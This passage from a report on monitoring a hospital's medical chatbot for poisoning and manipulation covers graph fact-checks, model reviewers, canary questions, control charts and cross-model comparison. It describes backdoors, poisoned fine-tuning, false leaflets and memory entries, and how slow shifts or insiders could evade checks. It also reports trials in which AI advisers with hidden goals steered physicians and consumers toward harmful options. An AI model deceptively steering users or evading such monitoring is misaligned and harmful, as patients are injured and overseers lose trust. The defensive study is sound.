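1. GPT-4 breaks the text into short claims, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "aspirin / may treat / headache". Its instructions tell it to leave out vague terms such as "a medication".
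2. Software uses embeddings to match each part of the claim to the closest entry in a knowledge graph, so "lung cancer" finds "lung carcinoma". Exact matches take priority.
3. The software looks up whether the graph contains that link. If the claim is negative, it reverses the result. The graph does not list aspirin as a treatment for haemorrhagic stroke, so "aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke" counts as true.
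4. It flags any passage with a claim that the graph does not support.

The team used a trimmed version of BIOS, a graph that software had compiled from PubMed articles. The trimmed version held 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 links.

Alber and colleagues report that the screen caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. Rearranging the F1 formula gives the precision:

P = (F1 × R) / (2R − F1) = (0.857 × 0.919) / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80

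Four out of five alarms were therefore correct, but only because harmful text was very common in the test. Together with the reported accuracy of 78.1%, these figures imply that about 71% of the passages were harmful and that the screen also flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. In another comparison, where people apparently extracted the claims by hand, the same calculation implies that half the passages were harmful and that the false-positive rate was about 22%.

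Most of the false alarms probably come from gaps in the graph, since the screen flags true claims as misinformation when they are missing from the graph. The team also tried UMLS, a large collection of linked medical vocabularies, but it contained only about 11% of the true relationships they tested. For example, it had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy.

*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) handles missing knowledge differently. Its system, FAITH, skips any claim whose terms it can't find in the graph, which avoids some false alarms but lets those claims through unchecked. It scores each remaining claim by the shortest path between its two terms, which may run through other concepts. A short path whose links resemble the claim gives a high score.

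Twenty UK clinicians rated answers to 16 medical questions, and FAITH's scores correlated with theirs at 0.696, higher than any other automatic method compared. FAITH was less good at finding the worst claim in an answer, with a precision of 65% and a recall of 59%. Performance fell when Zhou and colleagues deleted a fifth of the graph's concepts or added many false links. They did not test FAITH on a poisoned model.

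A graph check could reveal a false claim about a drug whether it came from training data, a prompt or a forged leaflet. A check that only compares the answer with its source can't do this. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) gives the example of a poorly chosen passage that supports giving aspirin to children with viral infections, although aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a dangerous condition, in these children. Its method therefore compares the answer with the source text and separately checks it against a graph.

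Graphs store general facts, not the details of a patient's case, so the check may miss a dose that is too high for someone with kidney disease. Like the drug-database checks described earlier, it will also miss bad advice that contains no false facts. It may also match a claim to the wrong relation. If the closest relation to "is safe with" is "interacts with", the false claim that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin would look supported. Alber's team saw a similar error early on, when their software matched negative relations to positive ones. The graph must also be accurate, because one false abstract was enough to distort the drug rankings that Yang and colleagues studied.

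### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose the chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day and 1 in 1,000 is harmful, which makes 10 harmful answers a day. With Alber's recall, the screen catches 9.2 of them on average. The number of false alarms depends on the share of the 9,990 harmless answers that it flags.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are correct | Review time at two minutes each |
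|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 8.4% | 3.6 hours |
| 5% | 500 | 1.8% | 17 hours |
| 22% | 2,200 | 0.4% | 74 hours |
| 56% | 5,600 | 0.2% | 187 hours |

The two lower rates are hypothetical, and the other two come from Alber's test. A chatbot's answers about drug leaflets may produce fewer false alarms than the research-style text in that test, but nobody has measured this. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be correct.

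The hospital could reduce the work with a second, different check on every flagged answer, such as a lookup in a drug interaction database. Suppose this check confirms 90% of the harmful answers and clears 90% of the harmless ones. The hospital could also limit the screen to high-risk drugs. Suppose these account for 1,500 of the day's answers and 6 of the 10 harmful ones. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the results would be:

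| Set-up | Harmful answers that reach the pharmacist | False alarms | Share correct | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers, one check | 9.2 | 500 | 1.8% | 17 hours |
| All answers, two checks | 8.3 | 50 | 14% | 1.9 hours |
| High-risk drugs, one check | 5.5 | 75 | 7% | 2.7 hours |
| High-risk drugs, two checks | 5.0 | 7 | 40% | 25 minutes |

Running two checks on every answer looks like the best choice here, because it misses only about one harmful answer a day and saves 15 hours of review. This assumes the checks make different mistakes. If both rely on the same graph, they will raise many of the same false alarms and miss the same errors.

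The software must also handle flagged answers while they await review. For high-risk drugs, it could withhold the answer and refer the patient to a pharmacist. That is reasonable for 80 patients a day, but at a false-positive rate of 56%, about 840 patients a day, more than half of those who ask about these drugs, would get no immediate answer.

### Asking the same question in different words

Another check is to send the chatbot a reworded copy of a patient's question and compare the two recommendations. In the tests by Yang and colleagues described earlier, rewording cut the average success rate of attacks on GPT-4o by 33 percentage points for prompt attacks and 43 for fine-tuning attacks. It helped Llama-3.3 70B much less. GPT-4o may have done better because it also did the rewording. An attacker can also train a model to defeat this defence.

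These results show that rewording can weaken an attack, but not that it can detect one. To detect an attack, the answers before and after rewording must differ on something that matters, and chatbots sometimes change their advice for harmless reasons. The hospital would first need to measure how often that happens when there is no attack.

Rewording works best against attacks that depend on exact wording. It may remove a secret trigger phrase, but it will keep the detail that the patient is 80, so a backdoor triggered by age would still work. If the software rewords only the patient's question, a malicious system prompt or leaflet will influence the answers to both versions equally. Rewording every question would double the number of answers the chatbot generates, so the hospital might check 500 randomly chosen questions a day, plus all questions about high-risk drugs.

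### Using another model as a reviewer

A second language model can read the chatbot's answers and flag those that look dangerous. In principle, it could catch almost any attack that produces visibly bad advice, including advice that depends on the patient's condition. But in Yang's experiment, GPT-4 told clean answers from malicious ones with an accuracy below 1%.

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested newer reviewers on the related task of checking agents that looked up patients' records and ordered drugs or tests. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies with one error each, such as the wrong patient or a dose ten times too high. Six open models then judged the correct and faulty runs separately.

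Reviewers who saw only the task and the final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs and about the same share of the faulty ones. When reviewers could also see the agent's actions and the records it had read, they flagged only about 6% of the correct runs, and their flag rate for faulty runs was 75 percentage points higher.

The reviewers were worse at spotting misreported clinical values when they were also given the agent's reasoning. In 9 of 40 verdicts that Ghafouri examined, the reviewer noted that a reported value contradicted the record but still called the run safe. MedGemma, a medical model, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the general model of the same size caught all nine. A hospital therefore shouldn't choose a reviewer just because its developer markets it as medical.

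When errors are rare, most warnings from even the strongest reviewer would be false alarms. Ghafouri calculates that 63% of its warnings would be correct if 5% of runs were faulty, but 25% if 1% were. At the hypothetical hospital's rate of 1 in 1,000, about 3% of its warnings would be correct.

Combining six reviewers barely helped, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Their majority verdict and a rule-based program together caught 97% of the errors, compared with 87% for the reviewers alone and 71% for the program alone. That result looks somewhat better than it should, because Ghafouri had used the same program to select the correct runs, so the program could not raise a false alarm on any of them. Still, the two methods clearly caught different errors. The program found every skipped laboratory check but no wrong drug or test codes, while the reviewers found nearly all of the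 wrong codes.

All the errors in this study were simple, isolated changes in a simulated record system, and none came from a poisoned model. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) compared a model reviewer with clinicians on 120 written answers. The clinicians judged 6.7% of the answers unsafe, and the reviewer judged 44% unsafe. The reviewer flagged all eight answers that the clinicians had flagged, but these made up only 15% of the answers it flagged. Eight unsafe answers are too few to establish that the reviewer would catch nearly all unsafe answers in practice.

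High agreement between an automated reviewer and people can be misleading when few answers are unsafe. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which models agreed with human annotators on 68% to 99% of safety judgements about answers to patients' questions. If clinicians judge only 6.7% of answers unsafe, a reviewer that calls every answer safe will agree with them 93% of the time.

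Before relying on a reviewer, the hospital should test it on known harmful answers and on ordinary ones. The reviewer should come from a different supplier than the chatbot, because models may miss the same errors, as *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns. It should also receive the patient's question, the approved leaflet and the relevant part of the record. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) also recommends testing reviewers with hostile input. A hidden instruction that the chatbot copies into its answer could influence the reviewer too.

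### Repeating fixed test questions

The hospital can also keep asking the chatbot questions with known safe answers. This can reveal a changed model, an altered system prompt or a false leaflet, provided the questions go through the same software and library that patients use.

Staff should repeat the questions after every known change, but suppliers do not announce them all. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 online model services hourly for more than four months, comparing the probabilities each model gave to a single next word. It found 37 suspected changes across 29 services. Two suppliers, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

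That method costs an estimated $0.14 a year, but it can't show whether a change is harmful. *AI Assurance* (2026) therefore recommends running test questions continuously and tracking the quality of the answers, since software that monitors only errors and delays won't detect slightly worse advice. The invented hospital runs its own copy of the model, so its supplier can't change it unannounced. But if the hospital uses GPT-4 to extract claims or review answers, those checks may change even if its staff change nothing.

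Suppose the hospital asks 200 questions every night and the chatbot normally gives a dangerous answer to 1% of them by chance, or about two a night. The software immediately asks each of those questions ten more times and alerts the pharmacist if at least three of the new answers are dangerous. Chance alone would cause such an alert about once in 12 years. If a false leaflet makes the chatbot answer one of the questions dangerously 80% of the time, the hospital has an 80% chance of detecting the problem on the first night and a 96% chance by the second. In reality, some questions will be harder than others, so staff should set the limits from each question's own history.

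The method can't detect a fault that affects none of the 200 questions. It will also miss an attack within one patient's conversation, or a false entry in the chatbot's memory of one patient. An insider who knows the questions could make sure the chatbot still answers them correctly. Few people should therefore have access to the list, and the pharmacist should replace some of the questions every month.

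### Tracking how often the chatbot recommends each drug

Some manipulation can be detected only by looking at many answers together. If a chatbot starts to favour one company's painkiller, each recommendation may still be medically acceptable. To notice the change, the hospital has to count how often the chatbot recommends each drug, vaccine and test, and break the counts down by age group, sex and major condition.

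A change as large as the drop in vaccine recommendations in Yang's fine-tuning experiment would be obvious within a day. An attacker who wanted to avoid notice would make a smaller, slower change.

A control chart is a standard way to separate a real change from daily variation. Suppose 400 patients a day ask which painkiller to take, and the chatbot normally recommends drug A to 20% of them, or 80. If chance is the only source of variation, the standard deviation is

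√(400 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 8

A simple chart raises an alarm when a day's count is more than three standard deviations above normal, which here means above 104. If someone gradually changes the chatbot so that drug A's share of recommendations rises by half a percentage point each week, or two more recommendations a day, the average daily count won't reach 104 until week 12. A chance high count will probably set off the alarm earlier, in about week 6.

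A cumulative sum chart can detect a slow rise sooner, because it adds up small differences over time. Each day it adds the number of recommendations *x*, subtracts the normal 80 and an allowance of 4, and never lets the total fall below zero:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + x − 80 − 4)

The hospital raises an alarm when *S* reaches 40, or five standard deviations. The table uses average counts and leaves out random variation.

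| Week | Recommendations a day | Daily change in the total | Total at the end of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 86 | +2 | 14 |
| 4 | 88 | +4 | 42 |

The alarm comes at the end of week 4, when the chatbot recommends drug A to 22% of patients. By then, about 140 more patients than normal have received the recommendation. Random variation could make the alarm come a week or more earlier or later.

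A chart with these settings gives a false alarm about once every two and a half years. But if the hospital tracks 50 drugs in each of four patient groups, it has 200 charts and should expect a false alarm about every five days. It could set a higher alarm threshold for most charts and keep the sensitive settings for drugs that carry a high risk or attract strong commercial interest.

General-purpose drift measures may be too coarse for this job. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which describes a procedure for auditing the brands that models recommend, includes the Population Stability Index among the standard tools. It compares the old and new share of each option:

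PSI = Σ (new − old) × ln(new / old)

If a chatbot's recommendations for painkillers A, B and C shift from 20%, 50% and 30% to 24%, 48% and 28%, the population stability index is about 0.01. Analysts often ignore values below 0.1, but at 400 recommendations a day, this shift means 16 more for drug A.

An alarm does not prove manipulation, because a flu outbreak, a new guideline or a different mix of patients can also change the figures. Staff should therefore track the questions and the patients' ages as well. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services used to predict which patients were at risk of hospitalisation. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring system detected a shift in a laboratory value that the model relied on. The case shows that input monitoring can work in a large health service, but it involved neither a chatbot nor an attack.

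Charts also can't detect a fault that was there from the first day, because it becomes part of what the hospital considers normal. A pharmacist should therefore compare the chatbot's rates with clinical guidelines before launch. Charts are slow to detect gradual changes in small groups of answers, such as those about a drug that comes up twice a week.

If the hospital runs several AI tools on the same model, it should review their results together. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) argues that problems may look rare when staff monitor discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions separately. For example, staff might not investigate one wrong statement about warfarin from a single tool, but they should investigate if three tools that share a model each produce one.

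### Comparing the chatbot with earlier versions and other models

A chatbot poisoned before launch may answer differently from models that were not poisoned. Abtahi and colleagues propose a framework called MEDLEY that uses these differences to detect poisoning. For a clinical language model, they suggest giving the same cases to GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and a specialised medical model, and having clinicians investigate suspicious patterns of disagreement.

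The hospital would first measure how often the models disagree in normal use, because even expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. It would then look for a sudden rise in disagreement for one patient group, a burst of disagreements that does not look like gradual drift, or repeated disagreement over one decision. For example, the chatbot and the other models might usually disagree on 5% of questions about blood thinners. A rise to 15% only among patients over 75 would justify an investigation, especially if the models' answers on other subjects had not changed.

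Comparing current models with their older versions can help distinguish a change in medical advice from a fault in one model. If current models from several suppliers agree with each other but differ from their older versions, medical advice has probably changed. If only one supplier's model differs, a fault in that model is more likely. This comparison requires models with separate origins, since two chatbots built on the same poisoned base model may give the same false answer.

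Abtahi and colleagues mark every MEDLEY configuration as unvalidated. They do not know how many alerts the system would raise, how many would be false or what it would cost to run. *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY A Multi-Model Approach Harnessing Bias in Medical AI* (2025) originally presented MEDLEY as a conceptual framework and demonstration for showing doctors a range of diagnostic opinions, and the idea of using it to detect poisoning came later.

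Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on whether comparing models can reveal an attack. Yang's unpoisoned models already differed enormously in how often they recommended a vaccine, so normal disagreement could hide an attack. Ghafouri found the opposite problem, with different models making the same mistakes. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) tested an alarm for a panel of models in which one becomes hostile. The alarm compared each model's pattern of errors in two periods, using questions with known answers. When the hostile behaviour filled a fifth of the later period, the measured change was 0.074, more than twice the 0.033 that occurred by chance. At a tenth, the change was 0.036, too close to chance to notice.

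The hospital could start by sending 500 of each day's questions, with identifying details removed, to the chatbot's previous version and one model from another supplier. If the answers to 20% of them disagreed, reading all 100 cases would take more than three hours a day. Charting the disagreement rate by drug and patient group would take much less time, and a pharmacist would need to read the cases only when a rate rose.

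### Watching what happens to patients

The hospital can look for the effects of the chatbot's advice on patients in prescriptions, emergency visits and complaints. In principle, this could reveal harm from any attack, including one that every check on the text had missed, but harm is slow to appear in these outcomes and hard to detect there.

Suppose 40 warfarin patients who use the chatbot normally come to the hospital with serious bleeding each year, and false advice about ibuprofen causes eight more cases. That is a 20% increase, but the yearly number varies by about six (√40) through chance alone, so the hospital could not tell the increase from an ordinary bad year. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that poisoning would often take 6 to 12 months to discover. This is only an expert estimate, but it seems plausible for a hospital that relies on patient outcomes to detect poisoning.

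Events that follow more directly from the chatbot's advice give more information. The hospital could count how many patients on warfarin report taking ibuprofen, or how often pharmacists have to correct something a patient learned from the chatbot. The chat window should let patients report a strange answer, and the report should include the exact answer and the software version.

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) says that developers should monitor drift and system stability, while the organisations that use the product should monitor safety in practice. It treats tracking real health outcomes as a long-term goal, partly because different organisations hold the data. For example, a patient who gets bad advice from one hospital's chatbot may end up in another hospital's emergency department.

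### Does privacy law prevent this monitoring?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy laws make poisoning harder to detect, because staff may have to compare many patients' records to see a pattern. They refer mainly to HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The argument is strongest for their scenario of scripted fake patients, where each visit looks genuine and only a comparison across patients could show that the visits were coordinated.

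The same article acknowledges that the law is less of a barrier than this suggests. HIPAA allows some uses of data for health care operations, and the GDPR has provisions for legitimate interests in Article 6(1)(f) and for public health in Article 9(2)(i). The article describes the remaining difficulties as operational hurdles that hospitals can overcome. The problem is caution and planning more than an outright ban, as many hospitals avoid large comparisons of identifiable records because they worry about breaking the rules.

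Under the GDPR, a public hospital generally can't rely on legitimate interests for its official tasks and would need another legal basis, such as a task in the public interest. The GDPR's public health provision also depends on EU or national law. Before monitoring starts, a hospital should get legal advice, then write down the purpose, the data it needs, who may see them and when it will delete them.

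Much of the monitoring needs little or no personal information. Fixed test questions can use invented patients. A control chart needs only daily counts, and software can check an answer against a knowledge graph inside the hospital's own systems. Privacy rules matter more when the hospital sends real conversations to an outside model, links them to later admissions or shares them with other hospitals. Before using an outside model, the hospital can remove identifying details and sign a data-processing agreement, or it can run the reviewing model on its own computers instead. Hospitals that use the same chatbot could share their recommendation rates without sharing records, as long as they leave out groups so small that someone might recognise a patient.

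### Which attacks each signal could reveal

The ratings below are judgements based on how each method works and on the limited tests available. "Good" means the signal would probably reveal the attack if the hospital had set it up well, and "some" means it might. The ratings apply to attacks that make the chatbot state something false and dangerous. If an attack only shifts the chatbot's preference between suitable drugs, the knowledge-graph screen cannot detect it in any row, and recommendation rates are the most useful signal.

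| Attack path | Knowledge graph | Reworded question | Model reviewer | Fixed questions | Recommendation rates | Other models | Patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False web text learned in pretraining | Good | **Blind** | Some | Some | **Blind** if present from launch | Some | Some |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data or feedback, no trigger | Good | Some | Some | Good | Some, if it arrives in an update | Good | Some |
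| Backdoor with a secret phrase | Some | Some | Some | **Blind** | **Blind** | **Blind** unless the sample includes the phrase | **Blind** |
| Backdoor tied to a patient feature | Some | **Blind** | Some | Good, if the questions include the feature | Some | Some | Some |
| Altered system prompt | Good | **Blind** | Some | Good | Good | Good, if the other models get the approved prompt | Some |
| Attack in a patient's message | Some | Some | Some | **Blind** | **Blind** | Some | **Blind** |
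| False leaflet | Good, if the graph has other sources | **Blind** | Good, if it reads the approved text | Good | Some | **Blind** if they read the same leaflet | Some |
| False entry in a patient's memory | Some | **Blind** | Some | **Blind** | **Blind** unless many patients have it | Some, if they do not read the memory | **Blind** |

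## Whether clinicians and patients notice manipulation

Most of the checks described so far end with a person. A pharmacist reads the flagged answers, a clinician approves a change to a record, and a patient decides whether to follow the advice. These checks work only if people recognise bad advice, and recent experiments give good reason to doubt that they do.

### The physician-steering trial

The most direct test is *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, which Barrit and colleagues posted as a preprint in October 2026. They recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight disciplines, all with experience in neurocritical care (intensive care for patients with serious brain conditions). The physicians made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases from that field with a chatbot's help.

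Each physician used the same model in two conditions without being told. In the aligned condition, the model had instructions to steer the physician towards the option experts had agreed was correct, and in the adversarial condition, towards one they had agreed was harmful.

The trial's main measure was the harmful-decision rate, the share of targeted decision points at which a physician chose the harmful option. A decision point was targeted if the model had an option to promote there, so the rate excludes the physicians' other decisions. The trial had 2,485 targeted decision points, about 11 per physician.

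| | Aligned | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

After statistical adjustment, the harmful-decision rate differed by 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). Clinical experience gave no clear protection.

Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with the adversarial model, 49 reported something unusual about it and 141 did not. Only two physicians in the trial suspected systematic steering. A hospital that relies on staff to report a strange chatbot would therefore hear from a minority, and most of those reports would not mention manipulation. The hospital would also need to know how often staff find something odd about a chatbot that works normally.

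Of the 225 physicians, 35 avoided the harmful option every time. If each had faced five or six adversarial decisions and chosen the harmful option 49% of the time by chance, only about six would have done so. Either these 35 worked differently or the steering was weaker in the cases they received. Finding out which would be very useful, because if they worked differently, hospitals could teach their approach to others.

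Yesil (2026), in *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions*, points out that the trial used simulated cases and deliberate steering, so it does not show that everyday tools behave this way. No patient was at risk, which may have made the physicians less careful than usual, although they would have less time to think on a busy ward. The trial also compared a harmful assistant with a good one rather than with no assistant. Physicians working alone would probably choose the correct option less often than the 83% seen with the good assistant, so part of the drop to 25% reflects the loss of good help.

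The result may not fully apply to the invented hospital, because many decisions in intensive care have no answer in a leaflet. A pharmacist can look up whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin in under a minute, but this helps only if the pharmacist does it.

### Do physicians resist ordinary bad advice?

Physicians did better against poor advice that wasn't designed to mislead them. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care physicians six difficult cases in which an AI system often recommended the wrong treatment. Physicians who received its simple recommendations made the best choice 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed them.

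Persuasion probably explains the difference. A chatbot with a harmful goal can answer each of a physician's doubts with a new argument, which a bare recommendation cannot do. Neither experiment compared the two formats directly, so this explanation is a guess.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also found that wrong AI advice had little effect on how accurately 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* attributes this to the physicians' clinical experience, since medical students deferred to the AI more on the same task. However, the physicians' first, unaided diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases. Wrong advice could hardly lower accuracy that was already so low, so the result is weak evidence that physicians resist it.

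A trial with an easier task found clear harm. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 14 percentage points lower than the other half after adjustment. If the errors did no harm in the three unaltered cases, the loss in the altered ones was about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

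Doctors may keep trusting wrong AI advice even after seeing the results of a treatment. *Врачи продолжали доверять ошибочным подсказкам искусственного интеллекта вопреки данным о выздоровлении* (Хусаинов, 2026), a Russian-language news report, describes two online experiments in which 223 doctors prescribed an unproven drug to fictional patients. An AI system labelled each patient as more or less likely to respond, and the doctors then learned whether the patient had recovered. They often kept following wrong labels even when the outcomes contradicted them. In one experiment, they failed to notice that the drug did not work.

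### Patients and false health advice

Patients have less medical knowledge than clinicians to check an answer against. Xu and colleagues also asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Accuracy fell by 21.1 percentage points when a wrong AI verdict came with an explanation written by a language model, and by 14.6 points when the wrong verdict came with only a confidence score.

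The chatbot's manner also matters. In 2026, Liao and Sundar ran an experiment, reported in *Chat but Verify*, with 477 US adults who believed they were testing a new health assistant. The assistant gave all of them false information, including the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Half the conditions used a plain version of the assistant, and half used a conversational one that made small talk, recalled earlier details and displayed its text letter by letter.

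People trusted the conversational version more, although they did not think it was more accurate or objective. They were less inclined to see it as a rigid machine incapable of judgement, and this alone made the false claims more credible.

The experiment also varied whether people could check the information. Some could not, some saw only a small warning icon, some had to click a button to check before continuing, and some could choose whether to click it. The icon alone made almost no difference. People who used the button found the false information less credible. Of the 122 people given the choice, 61 checked, according to Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian-language report.

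Those 61 may have been more sceptical from the start, so the required check is better evidence that checking itself helps. The conversation was scripted. Because all the tested claims were false, the experiment can't show whether checking would strengthen trust in correct advice or just make people doubt everything.

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, seem to disagree with Liao and Sundar about the effect of a chatbot's manner. They asked 115 people to rate 15 short health conversations and found that a confident or tentative tone made little difference to the ratings. But participants thought the chatbot sounded confident either way, and changing a few phrases alters a conversation much less than adding small talk and memory. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* supports Liao and Sundar, reporting that people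 could generally tell true content from false but found false content more credible in a conversational format.

In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, between 11% and 36% of participants accepted each piece of inaccurate advice as accurate. The share was lowest for heartburn and highest for a headache with disturbed vision, which can be an emergency. Self-rated health literacy was not significantly associated with trust. The researchers judged the accuracy of the advice without a clinician, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

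Patient satisfaction ratings would not reveal the manipulation. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people took advice on everyday decisions, including the choice of a weight-loss medication. Two of the AI advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option, and they raised the odds that people would prefer that option roughly five- to eightfold. In the consumer decisions, 86.8% of participants still called one of these advisers helpful, and 78.9% said the same of the other. The invented hospital could therefore receive excellent ratings for a chatbot that was promoting one company's painkiller.

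### What improves detection

Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's advice is a common proposal, but the evidence for it is mixed. Xu and colleagues assigned participants either to make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion or to see the suggestion first. Final accuracy did not differ between the two orders, but the share of "deferential" participants did, meaning those who got every case wrong in which the AI was wrong. Among physicians who received explanations from a language model, this share was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the suggestion first.

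That measure is crude. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time would get both of two such cases wrong 78% of the time (0.885²) without following anybody. Xu and colleagues overstate the result when they call it clear evidence for letting the clinician answer first. The practice is still sensible, partly because it leaves a record that lets the hospital see whether pharmacists keep changing correct judgements after reading the chatbot's answer.

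The evidence for a second opinion is stronger. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases, three of them with deliberately wrong ChatGPT recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green rating averaged across three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

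The trial can't separate the effect of the general warning from that of the case-by-case rating, and the true benefit could be quite small. Most of the benefit probably came from the rating, because physicians could use it to see which answers to distrust. Like any comparison between models, the rating would fail if the models shared the same error. Yazan (2026) likewise found that people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search were not. This is only an association, since people chose what to consult.

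Showing patients a second opinion can worsen their view of the doctor. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment with 135 adults in which an AI system gave a second opinion on a therapist's recommendation. When it disagreed, participants perceived more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier. The "doctor" was itself a chatbot, so a real clinician might fare better. A hospital can avoid the problem by settling disagreements before the patient receives an answer.

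General warnings do little. Liao and Sundar's warning icon failed, and disclaimers in Denecke and Gabarron's survey had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion. Many readers also don't notice labels. In a German experiment with a nutrition text, only about 42% of those who saw an "AI-generated" label reported that the text had mentioned a source (Hedrih, 2026, *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*).

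Other proposals remain recommendations. *When fluency outpaces provenance* argues that readers should be able to trace a health chatbot's claims to a source, but it does not measure whether this helps people catch more false advice. Xu and colleagues suggest asking a second clinician whenever the AI substantially changes the first one's assessment, but their study did not test this.

### Reviews that protect and reviews that only record approval

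A review adds protection when the reviewer has information the attacker does not control. If a pharmacist sees only the chatbot's answer and its reasons, their approval mostly shows that the answer was persuasive. The ratings below are judgements based on this evidence, and no trial has compared these reviews in a working hospital.

| Review | Likely protection |
|---|---|
| A pharmacist reads the answer and clicks "approve" | Little |
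| A pharmacist looks up the question in a separate reference, records a verdict and then reads the answer | Good for facts, weaker for a biased choice between suitable drugs |
| A second pharmacist countersigns after seeing the first approval | Little |
| A second pharmacist judges the question separately | Good, if the two use different references |
| A manager signs a monthly summary of approved answers | None against a single bad answer |
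| Patients rate the answer | None |

Adding a second pharmacist to check the chatbot's answers helps less if both read the same argument. Two pharmacists who each miss half of the dangerous answers would both miss a quarter of them if their errors were independent, but half if the same argument convinced both.

A pharmacist already reviews the first 1,200 real questions. If 15% of them concern high-risk drugs, doing a separate lookup first for those 180 would add six hours at two minutes each. That is manageable for a trial period, but with 10,000 questions a day, staff could do separate lookups only for a sample and for the answers that automated checks flag.

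The hospital should also measure how well its reviewers catch false answers. It can mix known false answers into the review queue and use software to keep them from reaching patients. If a pharmacist catches 24 of 40, recall is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 74%. The planted answers should include fluent medical reasons, because crude errors would overstate recall. If recall stays low even when reviewers can consult a separate reference, the hospital should not count the review as a safeguard.

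Reviewers may also have a legal reason to agree with the chatbot. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Studies such as *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* test this by asking people to judge a fictional physician who accepted or rejected an AI system's chemotherapy dose, so they don't show how courts decide. Still, a pharmacist who believes that disagreeing is legally risky could be reluctant to overrule an answer. A written hospital policy that supports documented disagreement, and a field for recording the reason, would make it easier to object.

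For patients, the easiest change is to remove the chatbot's small talk. When a patient asks about a dangerous drug combination, the chat window could also require them to open the relevant sentence on the drug regulator's website before continuing. If this check were optional and half of patients skipped it, as in Liao and Sundar's experiment, 150 of the 300 people who ask about ibuprofen each day would not see that sentence. The software should take the link from a fixed list, because a manipulated chatbot could otherwise send patients to a page that repeats the false claim.

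## Investigating and reporting suspected manipulation

When someone notices dangerous advice, the hospital has to find the cause before it can repair the chatbot, because deleting a false leaflet won't fix a poisoned model, nor will retraining the model correct the leaflet. An ordinary error may need only a better source or an extra check.

### Why the cause is easy to mistake

Goh and colleagues warn that tampering before deployment may leave no obvious trace when it later causes an incident. For example, a backdoor's trigger might be a phrase that happens to appear in one leaflet. The chatbot would give unsafe advice whenever it retrieved that leaflet and stop when staff removed it. Staff might then conclude that the leaflet was malicious and close the case, but the backdoor would still be in the model, and the next document with the phrase would activate it. If the leaflet contains no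 false claim and no instruction, it probably doesn't explain the unsafe advice on its own.

A poisoned model can also pass for one that makes ordinary mistakes, especially if it gives the false answer only to some patients.

### What the hospital must already have recorded

Investigators can replay a conversation only if the hospital stored everything the model received. The model's version number is not enough. Generative AI devices also change through their prompts, retrieval strategies and guardrails, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes. For each answer, the log should contain:

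- the versions of the model and every filter, and the settings for choosing words
- the full system prompt, the conversation and any memory entries the model read
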